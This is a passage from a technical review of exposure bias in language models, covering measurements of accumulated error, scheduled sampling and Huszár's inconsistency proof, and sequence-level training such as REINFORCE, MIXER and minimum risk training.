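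A model can have a low ratio and still write badly. For example, a program that picked words without looking at the prefix would have no exposure bias, but its output would be worthless. He and colleagues tested ScratchGAN, a method that trains a model to fool a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated text from real text. Most of its EB-C values were below 1, meaning the model did better on its own prefixes than on real ones. But ScratchGAN's developers acknowledged that it still performed worse than ordinary likelihood training.

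### Adding up the error

Arora and colleagues added up error over a whole text. They let GPT-2 write, and at each position they compared its probabilities for the next token with those of an oracle, a model that stands in for the expert. Their measure of error was the KL divergence. Let R(l) be the total over the first l tokens of the model's own text, and let ε be the average error per token on data prefixes. Then

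excess accumulated error = (R(l) − lε)/(lε) × 100%

For example, suppose ε is 0.1. Over 512 tokens, the total error would be 51.2 if conditioning on the model's own prefixes added no error. If the total is 71.4 instead, the excess is 39%. Dividing by lε helps show whether the excess per token grows with length, because a constant excess per token gives a flat line.

They tested a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and their oracle was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-103. The model continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens, with several ways of choosing the next token:

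| How the program chose tokens | Excess accumulated error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: always the most likely token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search: keeps the five best partial texts | 70% | 0.81 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2, which flattens the probabilities | 25% | 0.16 |
| Sampling from the 100 most likely tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that together hold 94% of the probability | 49% | 0.22 |
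| Human text | – | 0.03 |

The excess grew almost linearly with length. If the excess with greedy decoding rises in a straight line from 0 to 61% at 512 tokens, it is about 30% at 256 tokens. Doubling the length from 256 to 512 tokens then multiplies the total error by about 2.5, or by 2.3 with plain sampling, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth. Arora and colleagues call the growth in total error near-quadratic and take it as confirmation of the theory, but "near-quadratic" is too strong for these figures.

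Still, the effect isn't negligible. On the same assumption, the error per token at the end of a 512-token text is about 1.8 times its starting level with plain sampling and 2.2 times with greedy decoding. These figures are closest to the column in the first section's table where errors lead to lasting damage, but the rise is much smaller than the tenfold jump there.

Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, can fail to reflect the growth in error along a text. Arora and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between the logarithm of perplexity and the error per token on the model's own text. The logarithm's correlation with the error on data prefixes was 0.9997, which is expected because in theory the two differ only by a constant. Both correlations compare different lengths of text for a single model, so they don't show whether models with lower perplexity have less exposure bias.

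### Does the quadratic bound apply?

Ross and Bagnell's bound assumes that each step costs at most 1. The KL divergence has no maximum, so the bound can fail when KL is the cost. Suppose, for example, that every text has two tokens and real texts always begin with A. The model writes A first with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, and it predicts the second token perfectly after A. On data prefixes, its error is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, for the first token and 0 for the second. The average error ε is therefore about 0.005, and the bound, T²ε, would be about 0.02.

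The training text has no examples of what should follow B. Suppose there is one sensible continuation, and the model gives it a probability of one in a million. The error after B is then log 1,000,000, or 13.8. The model writes B 1% of the time, so this adds 0.138 to the total and brings it to about 0.148, seven times the supposed maximum. A smaller probability would raise the total further.

Arora and colleagues instead require the loss to be at least as large as a loss that counts each error as 1. A low training loss then guarantees a low error count, but this condition doesn't limit the KL divergence on unfamiliar prefixes. Their lower limit, Tε, can also fail. For example, if the model in He and colleagues' toy case began with B 90% of the time, the error on its second token would be only a fifth as large on its own prefixes as on data prefixes.

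A valid bound is possible if the loss on one token can't exceed some maximum M. By the inequality from the previous section, the distribution of the model's prefixes differs from that of real ones by at most √(Tε/2) in total variation. With plain sampling, this gives

R(T) ≤ Tε + MT√(Tε/2)

For a fixed ε, the second term grows as T to the power 1.5. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) proves another bound, for a student model that learns from a teacher. This bound requires a maximum loss, a minimum probability for every token, and a limit on how much more common any prefix can be in the student's text than in the teacher's. The example above violates the last condition, because B never begins a real text. Without such conditions, the theory doesn't predict how fast Arora and colleagues' total should grow.

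### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from decoding, the method of choosing tokens. He et al. mainly used plain sampling because they thought restricting the choice of tokens might hide exposure bias. Their results should therefore be compared with the 39% that Arora et al. found with plain sampling, not the 61% or 70% found when the program chose the most likely text.

Sequence length explains some of the remaining difference. If the 39% excess error built up steadily over 512 tokens, the error after 100 tokens would be about 15% above normal. He et al. found an excess of about 1% at that point, so a large gap remains.

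The choice of distance could explain much of it. Suppose that two tokens are possible and the oracle gives each a probability of 0.5. If the model gives one of them 0.01, the total variation distance is 0.49 and the KL divergence is 1.6. If the model gives it 0.0001, the total variation distance rises only to about 0.5, but the KL divergence rises to 3.9. A model that becomes overconfident on odd prefixes therefore looks much worse on Arora and colleagues' measure. He and colleagues' ratio, EB-C, also has an upper limit. The small model's total variation error was already about 0.3 on data prefixes, and since the distance can't exceed 1, EB-C couldn't have been much above 3.

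Total variation and KL divergence are both valid measures. Total variation is closer to what a reader would notice in a single sampled token, since tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 are both rarely sampled. KL divergence, which training minimizes, is more sensitive to how little probability a model gives a sensible continuation.

The two experiments also used different oracles. In He and colleagues' experiment, the large model generated the small model's training data, so its probabilities are correct by definition. Arora and colleagues' oracle only approximates human writing, and they used it on text unlike the articles it was trained on. Once a passage has gone wrong, the oracle's predictions of what a person would write next may become unreliable. Some of the measured error could come from the oracle itself, or both models could make the same mistake, which the measurement would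 miss. The GPT-2 model they tested had also been trained on general web pages, so even the Wikipedia prefixes were not a sample of its training data.

He and colleagues have the stronger evidence about short stretches of sampled text, since their study includes scrambled controls and human ratings. But their longest prefix was only 100 tokens, so they can't rule out the slow growth that Arora and colleagues found in longer texts.

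### Later versions of the same tests

*DistillLens* (2026) applies a modified version of Arora and colleagues' measure to student models, with the teacher as the oracle, although a teacher can be unreliable on a student's text. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) also compares a student with its teacher, in models that handle images as well as text. It adds up the KL divergence on reference prefixes and on the student's own prefixes, over answers of more than 100 tokens, and reports that the gap between the two totals widens with length. That gap would widen even if the student did worse by the same small amount at every token, so the result is evidence that the student does worse on its own prefixes, but not that the harm per token grows.

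He et al. also warned that comparing a model's output with only one reference answer can be misleading. If the prompt is "What did you do yesterday?", the model may generate a reply about going to school, while the reference is about watching a movie. Starting the model's reply with "I watched" makes the reference much easier to match, so the model's own prefix looks harmful even though it led to a good reply.

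The same problem affects a recent measurement of diffusion language models, which start with a masked answer and fill it in over many steps. *MemDLM* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss on the model's own partial answers rose steeply relative to the loss on partly masked reference answers. But it measured both losses against the reference answer, so a valid alternative answer would count as an error.

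### Repetition in GPT-2

Repetition is one kind of damage that can be seen without an oracle. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, studied loops in which a model repeats the same phrase over and over. They gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of web texts and let it continue each one. About 93% of the texts ended in a loop with greedy decoding, compared with fewer than 1% with sampling.

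They reasoned that if exposure bias causes the loops, the model should make mistakes before a loop begins, and those mistakes should put it in an internal state that it didn't reach in training. To check for mistakes, they compared 50 generated passages with the real ones, using only the text before the loop. They could tell which was which 78% of the time. RoBERTa, a different kind of language model, also assigned the generated text a lower probability than real text, especially just after the prompt.

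Chiang and Chen checked GPT-2's internal states by counting how many states from real text lay close to each one. Scrambled text had few such neighbors throughout. With greedy decoding, the number fell quickly and dropped below the level for real text about ten tokens before the repetition started. With sampling, it fell only slightly. They concluded that any faults in sampled text are less likely to come from exposure bias, which fits what He and colleagues found.

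They also looked at what keeps a loop going. They placed a sentence after an unrelated passage one, two or three times, and measured how closely GPT-2's next words matched it on a scale from 0 to 1. For the opening sentences of real articles, the average match was 0.15 after one appearance, 0.33 after two and 0.49 after three. For phrases from GPT-2's own loops, it was 0.45, 0.68 and 0.89. Each repetition makes another one more likely.

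This is the clearest example of compounding in the early studies, but teacher forcing may not be the only cause. Real text contains refrains, lists and standard phrases, so a model can reasonably give a high probability to repeating a line that has already appeared three times. Greedy decoding turns that probability into a certainty, as in the toy case. Chiang and Chen say only that exposure bias is likely to be part of the cause, and their two conditions are necessary for it but don't prove it. They also doubt that the quadratic bound matters much for tasks such as translation and captioning, where texts are short.

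### Drift in sampled text

Sampling largely avoids loops, but it can make the text drift toward being less predictable. A model's entropy measures how uncertain it is about the next token. In human writing, the average unpredictability per token stays about the same throughout a text. If a model's uncertainty matched its real error rate and errors didn't accumulate, its entropy on its own text should also stay level, close to its average loss on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reports that entropy rose instead, in both GPT-2 and a recurrent network. A likely cause is that sampling sometimes picks an odd token, which makes the next one harder to predict and another odd choice more likely.

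This test needs no oracle or reference answer, so it avoids two weaknesses of the other measurements. But entropy doesn't measure quality, and a text can become less predictable because it has become more inventive. In theory, entropy can also rise even when the model is accurate on human text, since the entropy at step t can drift from the loss by an amount that grows as the square root of t.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) repeated the test with newer models of different sizes, averaging over 5,000 generated texts. Entropy again rose as the texts got longer. It rose more slowly in larger models on programming problems, but about as fast in large models as in small ones on Wikipedia articles and stories.

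## Did scheduled sampling help?

Scheduled sampling raised scores in its first tests, on image captioning, parsing and speech recognition. Later tests with transformers found small gains or none. The method is also flawed because it can train a model to continue its own text with words that don't fit. It has worked best on tasks where the correct next step is still known after the model makes a mistake.

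### How it works

At each position in a training text, the training program makes a random choice, like a coin flip. It adds either the true token to the prefix or the token the model has just predicted. Bengio and colleagues made the true token less likely as training went on, because a new model's predictions are almost random and would teach it little. They suggested three schedules, where a is the chance of the true token and i is the number of batches of training examples so far:

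- **Linear:** a = max(m, k − ci), where m is the lowest chance allowed
- **Exponential:** a = kⁱ, with k below 1
- **Inverse sigmoid:** a = k/(k + e^(i/k)), with k at least 1

The constants k and c control how quickly the chance of feeding the model the true previous token falls. With k = 0.9999, the exponential schedule lowers this chance to 0.74 after 3,000 batches and 0.37 after 10,000. The inverse sigmoid schedule falls more slowly at first and then faster. With k = 1,000, the chance is still 0.98 after 3,000 batches but only 0.04 after 10,000.

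Scheduled sampling uses the same loss as teacher forcing. The model has to predict the next token of the original text, whatever the prefix contains.

### The wrong target

Suppose the training text is "yesterday she called her brother", and the model begins with "she" instead of "yesterday". That is a good start, since "she called her brother yesterday" means the same thing. But the targets don't move:

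| Position | Prefix | Target | Model's prediction | Token added to the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | yesterday | she | model's |
| 2 | she | she | called | model's |
| 3 | she called | called | her | true |
| 4 | she called called | her | her | true |
| 5 | she called called her | brother | brother | – |

Suppose the reference text has "she called" at positions 2 and 3, but the model samples "she" at position 1. At position 2 it sensibly predicts "called", and the loss penalizes it for not writing "she she". If "called" is then fed back in, the model is trained at position 3 to write "she called called". In DAgger, an expert would read the prefix "she" and supply "called" as the target, but scheduled sampling has no expert and keeps the reference word as the target.

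The flaw affects only some replacements. If the model had begun with "today", the next target, "she", would still have fitted, and the model would have received useful training in continuing from a word it had generated. So whether scheduled sampling helps depends partly on how often the original next word still makes sense after a replacement.

### The first results

Bengio and colleagues trained a captioning model on 75,000 images. Scheduled sampling raised its BLEU score from 28.8 to 30.6 and its CIDEr score from 89.5 to 92.1. Both scores measure overlap with human captions. They also used scheduled sampling in the system that won a major captioning competition in 2015.

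Bengio et al. tested whether the model's own predictions mattered by replacing true tokens with random words from the dictionary instead. This raised BLEU to 29.2 and CIDEr to 90.9, about a fifth of scheduled sampling's BLEU gain and half of its CIDEr gain. That part of the improvement can't come from practice with the model's own mistakes. It looks more like regularization, as Schmidt later argued about such methods in general.

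The second task was parsing, in which the model writes out the grammatical structure of a sentence as a series of symbols. With scheduled sampling, accuracy rose from 86.5 to 88.1 out of 100. The model had only 40,000 training sentences, and Bengio and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether the gain came from less overfitting or from a smaller mismatch between training and use.

The largest gain came in speech recognition, where the model labeled each short frame of a recording. When trained with teacher forcing, it mislabeled 15% of frames if given the true previous labels and 46% if given its own. The best schedule reduced the 46% to 34.5%. The gap between 15% and 46% shows severe exposure bias, but the case is unusual. The same label often continues for several frames, so a model that always receives the true previous label can do well by copying it and making little use of the sound.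 Such a model resembles the copying program in the section on theory, which repeats any mistake it makes.

### Huszár's proof

A training method is consistent if it recovers the true distribution given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Teacher forcing is consistent, but Huszár (2015) proved in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that scheduled sampling is not.

The proof uses texts of two tokens. Let P be the true distribution and Q the model's. With unlimited data and a fixed chance a of the true token, scheduled sampling minimizes the sum of three terms:

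1. KL(P₁‖Q₁), the error on the first token
2. a × the average of KL(P(second token | z)‖Q(second token | z)), where z is a first token from real text
3. (1 − a) × the average of KL(P₂‖Q(second token | z)), where z is a first token sampled from the model

The first two terms are zero when the model is exactly right, but the third usually isn't. It covers the case where the model's own first token has replaced the real one, so the target is the second token of a text whose real first token isn't in the input. P₂ is the distribution of second tokens over all texts, whatever their first token. The third term therefore rewards the model for ignoring the first token.

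Suppose half of all texts are "New York" and the other half "Los Angeles". When the prefix "New" comes from the data, the target is always "York". When it comes from the model, the original text is equally likely to be either city, so the target is "York" half the time and "Angeles" half the time. The best prediction under this objective is

probability of "York" after "New" = a + (1 − a)/2

At a = 0.5 this is 0.75, so a quarter of the model's texts are "New Angeles" or "Los York". At a = 0, half are. More data can't correct this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

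As a approaches 0, the best model under this objective predicts each word from its position alone and ignores the prefix. Huszár acknowledged that such a model might recover from mistakes more easily, but thought it defeated the purpose. He suggested that the method succeeded in captioning because training stopped before it converged and perhaps found a better model by luck.

The task may also explain some of that success. If the model received a photograph of New York along with the text, it could predict "York" after any first word, and the prefix would hardly matter. In speech recognition, the recording largely determines each label, so ignoring the previous labels does little harm. A caption depends partly on the image and partly on the words already written. Huszár's objection is most serious for a model that continues a story, because it has only the prefix.

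### Results with transformers

Under teacher forcing, a transformer can process every position of a training text at once, because all the prefixes are known in advance. Scheduled sampling is much slower because the model must predict tokens one after another. *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers* (Mihaylova and Martins, 2019) avoids this by running the model twice. The first pass predicts every token using the true text as the prefix. The second pass uses a prefix that mixes these predictions with true tokens. On two translation tasks, the results were close to those of teacher forcing.

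In this version, the model makes each prediction from a clean prefix, so its input never contains the runs of related mistakes that can occur in free-running generation. In *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019), Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues repeated the first pass several times, feeding each mixture back into the model. They proved that if only the model's tokens are used and there are at least as many passes as tokens, the prefix has the same distribution as freely generated text. On a small dialogue model, one pass took about a third longer than teacher forcing, while the original method took about 360 times as long.

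| Task | Model size (parameters) | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (BLEU) | 1 million | 14.11 | 14.73 |
| Summaries, greedy decoding (ROUGE-2) | 60 million | 20.18 | 22.09 |
| Summaries, beam search (ROUGE-2) | 60 million | 24.74 | 25.19 |
| Summaries, greedy decoding (ROUGE-2) | 210 million | 29.25 | 29.42 |
| Summaries, beam search (ROUGE-2) | 210 million | 30.98 | 30.35 |
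| Translation (BLEU) | 210 million | 28.74 | 28.57 |

ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of adjacent words a summary shares with a reference. The dialogue figures are averages over five runs, and 14.73 is the best of 17 settings, so the real gain is probably smaller than 0.62. (The abstract gives a gain of 1.6 points, which doesn't match the results in the paper.)

Duckworth and colleagues suggested that translation didn't benefit because its outputs are short. The summarization results don't fit this explanation well, since the larger model handled texts up to three times as long as those the smaller model handled, yet gained less from scheduled sampling. The larger model's size may have mattered more, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and may need less regularization. In dialogue, one pass and ten passes at the same settings gave the same average score, 14.55. If the benefit came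 from practice with realistic mistakes, ten passes should have helped more than one.

Other researchers tried to choose the replacement tokens more carefully. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) ties the chance of a replacement to the position in the sentence, and *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) ties it to the model's confidence. Another variant, described in *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), adds random noise to the model's scores before picking a token. According to the confidence study, a translation model already predicts about 70% of the tokens in a standard English–German training set correctly, so replacing half the tokens in a prefix with the model's predictions would change only about 15% of the prefix. None of these variants corrects a target that no longer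 fits the changed prefix.

### What the models learned

Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested Huszár's prediction that scheduled sampling teaches a model to ignore its prefix (here, the translation so far). For 100 sentence pairs, they traced how much each predicted word depended on the source sentence and how much on the prefix. As a translation got longer, teacher-forced models relied increasingly on the prefix, while models trained with scheduled sampling kept relying more on the source.

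Korakakis and Vlachos consider this an advantage in translation, because the source sentence is always correct and the model's own prefix may not be. But it had a cost, which they measured by giving the models correct prefixes from the reference translation. These are the BLEU scores of a transformer on German–English translation:

| Training | Model's own prefixes | Correct prefixes |
|---|---|---|
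| Teacher forcing | 34.08 | 35.96 |
| Scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 29.84 |
| Scheduled sampling with a penalty for forgetting | 35.19 | 33.17 |

Scheduled sampling raised the score by 0.57 points on the model's own prefixes and lowered it by 6.12 on correct ones. Vietnamese–English translation and recurrent networks showed the same pattern, with gains of 0.4 to 0.9 points and losses of 5 to 7. The models hadn't learned to ignore the prefix completely, because then its source would have made no difference.

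Korakakis and Vlachos attribute the loss to catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the parameters that matter most for predictions after correct prefixes. It recovered about half of the loss and improved the translations the model generated by itself. Human judges rated these slightly higher for accuracy of meaning, at 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.35 for scheduled sampling without the penalty and 4.23 for teacher forcing.

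The first row of the table also gives a rough upper limit on the harm from exposure bias in this task. Replacing the teacher-forced model's own prefixes with perfect ones raised its score by only 1.88 points. That gain probably overstates the harm, because a correct prefix also steers the model toward the reference's wording, as He and colleagues warned.

### Does a correct label make the difference?

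Two late-2026 studies reached opposite conclusions about training a retriever on its own predictions. Both used questions that require facts from several passages. The retriever picks a passage, adds it to the question and searches again, so the passages it has already picked serve as its prefix.

Hu and Ji (2026), in *S²LMR*, trained a retriever to find three related facts scattered through a long text. It found all three 99.2% of the time when trained on correct prefixes and 94.8% when trained on prefixes from its own predictions. When they increased the number of passages from 100 to 400,000, the success rate of a retriever trained on predicted prefixes fell from 99.4% to 88.0%. Its failure rate at a single step rose from 0.4% to 10%, while the rate for a matching retriever trained on correct prefixes stayed below 3%.

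*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* reports the opposite. Replacing half of the correct prefixes with ones the retriever had produced raised the share of questions for which it found every necessary passage from 44.6% to 50.5%. To find out where the gain came from, the researchers gave both retrievers the same prefixes and checked whether they picked a missing passage next:

| Wrong passages in the prefix | Teacher forcing | Training on its own prefixes |
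|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| One | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Two or more | 14.5% | 29.2% |

They also deleted the incorrect passages from flawed prefixes, which raised the teacher-forced retriever's success rate from 20.8% to 32.1%. Its own mistakes had therefore lowered its success rate by 11.3 points, compared with only 2.2 points for the other retriever. This is clearer evidence of harm than most studies of text provide, because the correct passages are known and the comparison changes only the prefix.

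One difference between the studies may be the labels. Hu and Ji based their test on Beam Retriever, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering*. When the order of the passages is known, Beam Retriever's target at the second step is always the second passage. If the retriever made a mistake at the first step, the first passage is still missing, but training marks it as irrelevant, which is the same fault as in the "she she" example. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, the target is the earliest passage still missing, and the retriever isn't penalized for picking another missing one.

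If Hu and Ji kept Beam Retriever's labels, some of the harm they found came from wrong targets, but other explanations are possible. Their retriever rarely failed on texts of the length it was trained on, so it had few mistakes to learn from. In the other study, 70% of the prefixes for questions that needed four passages contained a wrong passage by the third step. That study also kept correct prefixes for half of the training. Neither study held the prefixes fixed and changed only the labels, which would settle the question.

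Still, a further experiment in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* suggests that wrong passages in the prefix aren't harmful in themselves. Inserting unsuitable passages into correct prefixes, with the right labels, raised the success rate from 44.6% to 47.9%. Using the retriever's real mistakes, collected once at the start, gave 48.4%, and collecting new mistakes after each round of training gave the full 50.5%. So more than half of the gain didn't require the retriever's own mistakes, much as random words produced part of the gain in captioning. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between 47.9% and 48.4% means little.

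Training entirely on a model's own predictions is a harder test, because there are no correct prefixes to compensate for bad targets. Results are available for several tasks:

| Task | Teacher forcing | Only the model's own predictions | Is the target still right after a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning (BLEU) | 28.8 | 11.2 | Often not |
| Dialogue (BLEU) | 14.1 | 4.0 | Often not |
| Speech (frames mislabeled) | 46.0% | 35.8% | Yes |
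| Retrieval (all passages found) | 44.6% | 49.3% | Yes |

In dialogue, Duckworth and colleagues used teacher forcing for the first half of training, and the model still failed. Models also failed at parsing, often producing invalid structures. Results improved in speech and retrieval because a wrong choice doesn't change the correct answer. The label for a frame depends on the sound, and the missing passages depend on the question. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits the theory behind DAgger, which requires a correct label for every situation the learner reaches.

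Scheduled sampling is still used for problems of this kind. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts how a reactor accident unfolds. The target is the true state at the next time step, so training teaches the model to return to the correct course after a small error, whereas ordinary text has no fixed course to return to.

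### Training without labels

Adversarial training, which ScratchGAN uses, doesn't need a target after each prefix, because the model learns by trying to fool a second network, the discriminator. In Lamb and colleagues' professor forcing, the discriminator compares the model's internal states under teacher forcing and in free-running generation, and training makes the two harder to tell apart. Lamb and colleagues found that this improved long samples. But it also improved the likelihood the model assigned to unseen text, and they described it as a regularizer, so Schmidt's objection applies here too.

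Generative adversarial networks (GANs) for text compare generated text with real text. Huszár's theoretical argument for trying this is that, unlike teacher forcing, it directly penalizes a model for writing texts that would never occur. But the method is hard to apply to language because, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) explains, picking a word is not a differentiable operation, so the discriminator's output can't be used directly to work out how to adjust the model's parameters.

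Several research groups nevertheless reported that GANs wrote better text than teacher-forced models. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) found that these comparisons had measured quality but neglected diversity. A model can score well on quality by writing only a few safe sentences, and a teacher-forced model can make the same trade by sampling at a lower temperature, which favors its most likely tokens. When Caccia and colleagues compared the models across a range of temperatures, the teacher-forced ones combined quality and diversity better than the GANs. They concluded that exposure bias did less damage than researchers had thought. The comparison supports this conclusion only indirectly, because GANs are hard to train, and that difficulty could have cancelled out any benefit from learning on their own output.

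## Did training on whole sequences help, and for the reason given?

Training on whole generated texts usually raised the score used as the reward. In translation, it also reduced hallucinations (fluent translations unrelated to the source) on unfamiliar subjects. But the effect of exposure bias is hard to isolate because this training makes two changes at once. The model trains on its own prefixes, and the objective becomes a measure of quality instead of likelihood. The experiments that come closest to separating these changes suggest that much of the gain comes from the new objective, so the gains alone are weak evidence about exposure bias.

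### Learning from a score

Sequence-level training avoids the wrong targets of scheduled sampling, because it doesn't need a correct next token. The model writes a complete text, and a program scores it, for example by its BLEU overlap with a reference translation. The basic algorithm is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. When the model has sampled a text y, REINFORCE changes the parameters in proportion to

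(r(y) − b) × ∇ log p(y)

Here r(y) is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. The last factor is the gradient of the log probability of y, which is the direction that increases that probability fastest. Teacher forcing would move the parameters in the same direction if y were a training text. So REINFORCE is like teacher forcing on the model's own outputs, except that it makes an output less likely if its reward is below the baseline.

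The baseline, b, reduces noise in the updates without changing their average. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) shows that its average contribution is b times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. Suppose a model can write only two captions, each with probability 0.5, which earn rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. Its one parameter is the log of the ratio of the better caption's probability to the worse one's. Without a baseline, the update is +0.30 if the model samples the better caption and −0.25 if it samples the worse one, so the average is 0.025 but half the updates make the better caption less likely. With a baseline of 0.55, the update is +0.025 in both cases.

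In self-critical training, the baseline is the reward of the caption the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. A sampled caption becomes more likely only if its reward is higher than this baseline. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), which still trains captioning models this way, points out that every token in a caption gets the same reward. A good word in a bad caption therefore loses probability along with the other words, and only many samples can correct this.

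### MIXER and minimum risk training

REINFORCE fails if the model starts out random. With 10,000 words to choose from at each step, it would almost never write anything that earned a reward. MIXER, the method that Ranzato and colleagues proposed when they named exposure bias, starts from likelihood training and moves gradually to rewards:

1. Train the model by teacher forcing.
2. Keep teacher forcing for all but the last two or three tokens of each text. Let the model write those, and train them with REINFORCE.
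3. Let the model write two or three more tokens, and train again.
4. Repeat step 3 until the model writes the whole text.

MIXER did better than teacher forcing on all three tasks they tried, and better than their version of scheduled sampling:

| Task | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
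| Captions (BLEU) | 27.80 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, compared many candidate translations of the same sentence. The risk is the average loss of the model's translations:

risk = Σ P(y | x) × Δ(y, y*), summed over all possible translations y

Here x is the source sentence, y* is the reference, and Δ is a loss such as minus the BLEU score. Suppose three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83.

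Nobody can sum over all possible translations, so Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100 and replaced P with

Q(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α, summed over the sampled translations y′

They set α to 0.005, which makes the weights nearly equal. A translation a million times as probable as another gets only 7% more weight, so a good but improbable candidate still counts.

Minimum risk training raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points on Chinese–English test sets, but by only about 1.5 points on English–French and English–German. Shen and colleagues suggested that the Chinese–English gain was larger partly because those sentences had four reference translations each instead of one. That explanation concerns the quality of the reward, not prefixes. Two human judges who compared 100 Chinese–English translations preferred minimum risk training in just over half the cases and likelihood training in just under a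 quarter. *COMO* (2026) applies the method to a system that reads images of molecules, and gives exposure bias as a reason.

### Which change helped?

In Ranzato and colleagues' headline-writing task, the results depended on which measure served as the reward. That choice shouldn't have mattered much if the main benefit came from practice on the model's own prefixes. Teacher forcing gave a BLEU score of 8.16. MIXER raised it to 9.32 with BLEU as the reward but lowered it to 5.80 with ROUGE-2 as the reward, although the model practiced on its own text both times. The mismatch mattered less for ROUGE-2. Training on BLEU raised it to 15.1, an increase about two-thirds as large as the one from training on ROUGE-2 itself.

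Rennie and colleagues ran a fuller version of this test on captions, with four different rewards. The first row gives the scores after likelihood training, and the other rows show how much each reward changed them:

| Reward in training | CIDEr | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood) | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
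| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each measure rose most when it was the reward. Training on METEOR left the other three lower than likelihood training did, so training on the model's own captions can't have been enough by itself to improve them. Training on CIDEr raised all four, which suggests a real improvement and not just exploitation of one measure. The likelihood-trained model had already had some scheduled sampling, with up to a quarter of its prefix tokens coming from its own predictions, so the 15-point gain in CIDEr was in addition to any gain from scheduled sampling.

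A model's score can change without a matching change in the quality of its text. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that reinforcement learning raised BLEU but barely changed human ratings. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), training on BLEURT, a trained model that scores translations, cut the BLEU score for Japanese–English from 28.8 to 20.8. But human judges found that this training made translations less likely to leave out part of the meaning.

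Two other methods change the objective without training on the model's own output. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (*Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, 2016) trained models on altered copies of the reference, choosing copies with a high reward more often. This beat ordinary likelihood training in speech recognition and translation. Pang and He (*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, 2020) trained only on the reference texts but gave more weight to tokens the model already predicted with confidence. Their models did better than models trained with likelihood or policy-gradient methods (the family that includes REINFORCE) on summarization, question generation and translation.

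Some evidence suggests that training on the model's own text does contribute something, at least when the objective scores good candidates above bad ones. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) compares several ways of scoring whole sequences and finds that the best results require candidates generated by the current version of the model. In the same experiments, the sequence-level loss also had to be combined with an ordinary token-level loss.

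### Hallucination on unfamiliar subjects

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for harm from exposure bias that average scores might hide. They suspected that teacher forcing makes a translation model rely too heavily on the words it has already written. This would rarely matter on familiar text, where the first words are usually right, but on an unfamiliar subject a bad start could lead the model to write a fluent sentence unrelated to the source.

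They trained German–English transformers on medical text and tested them on IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles. After likelihood training, they continued with minimum risk training on the same medical data, using four sampled candidates per sentence and a loss based on BLEU. They did this with and without label smoothing, which trains a model to leave some probability for every token so that it doesn't become too confident. Two native German speakers judged 500 of each system's translations of the non-medical text, counting a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source.

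| Training | BLEU, medical text | BLEU, other subjects | Hallucinations, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 58.3 | 9.7 | 35% |
| Likelihood, then minimum risk | 58.4 | 10.2 | 29% |
| Likelihood with label smoothing | 58.9 | 11.2 | 33% |
| The same, then minimum risk | 58.8 | 12.0 | 26% |

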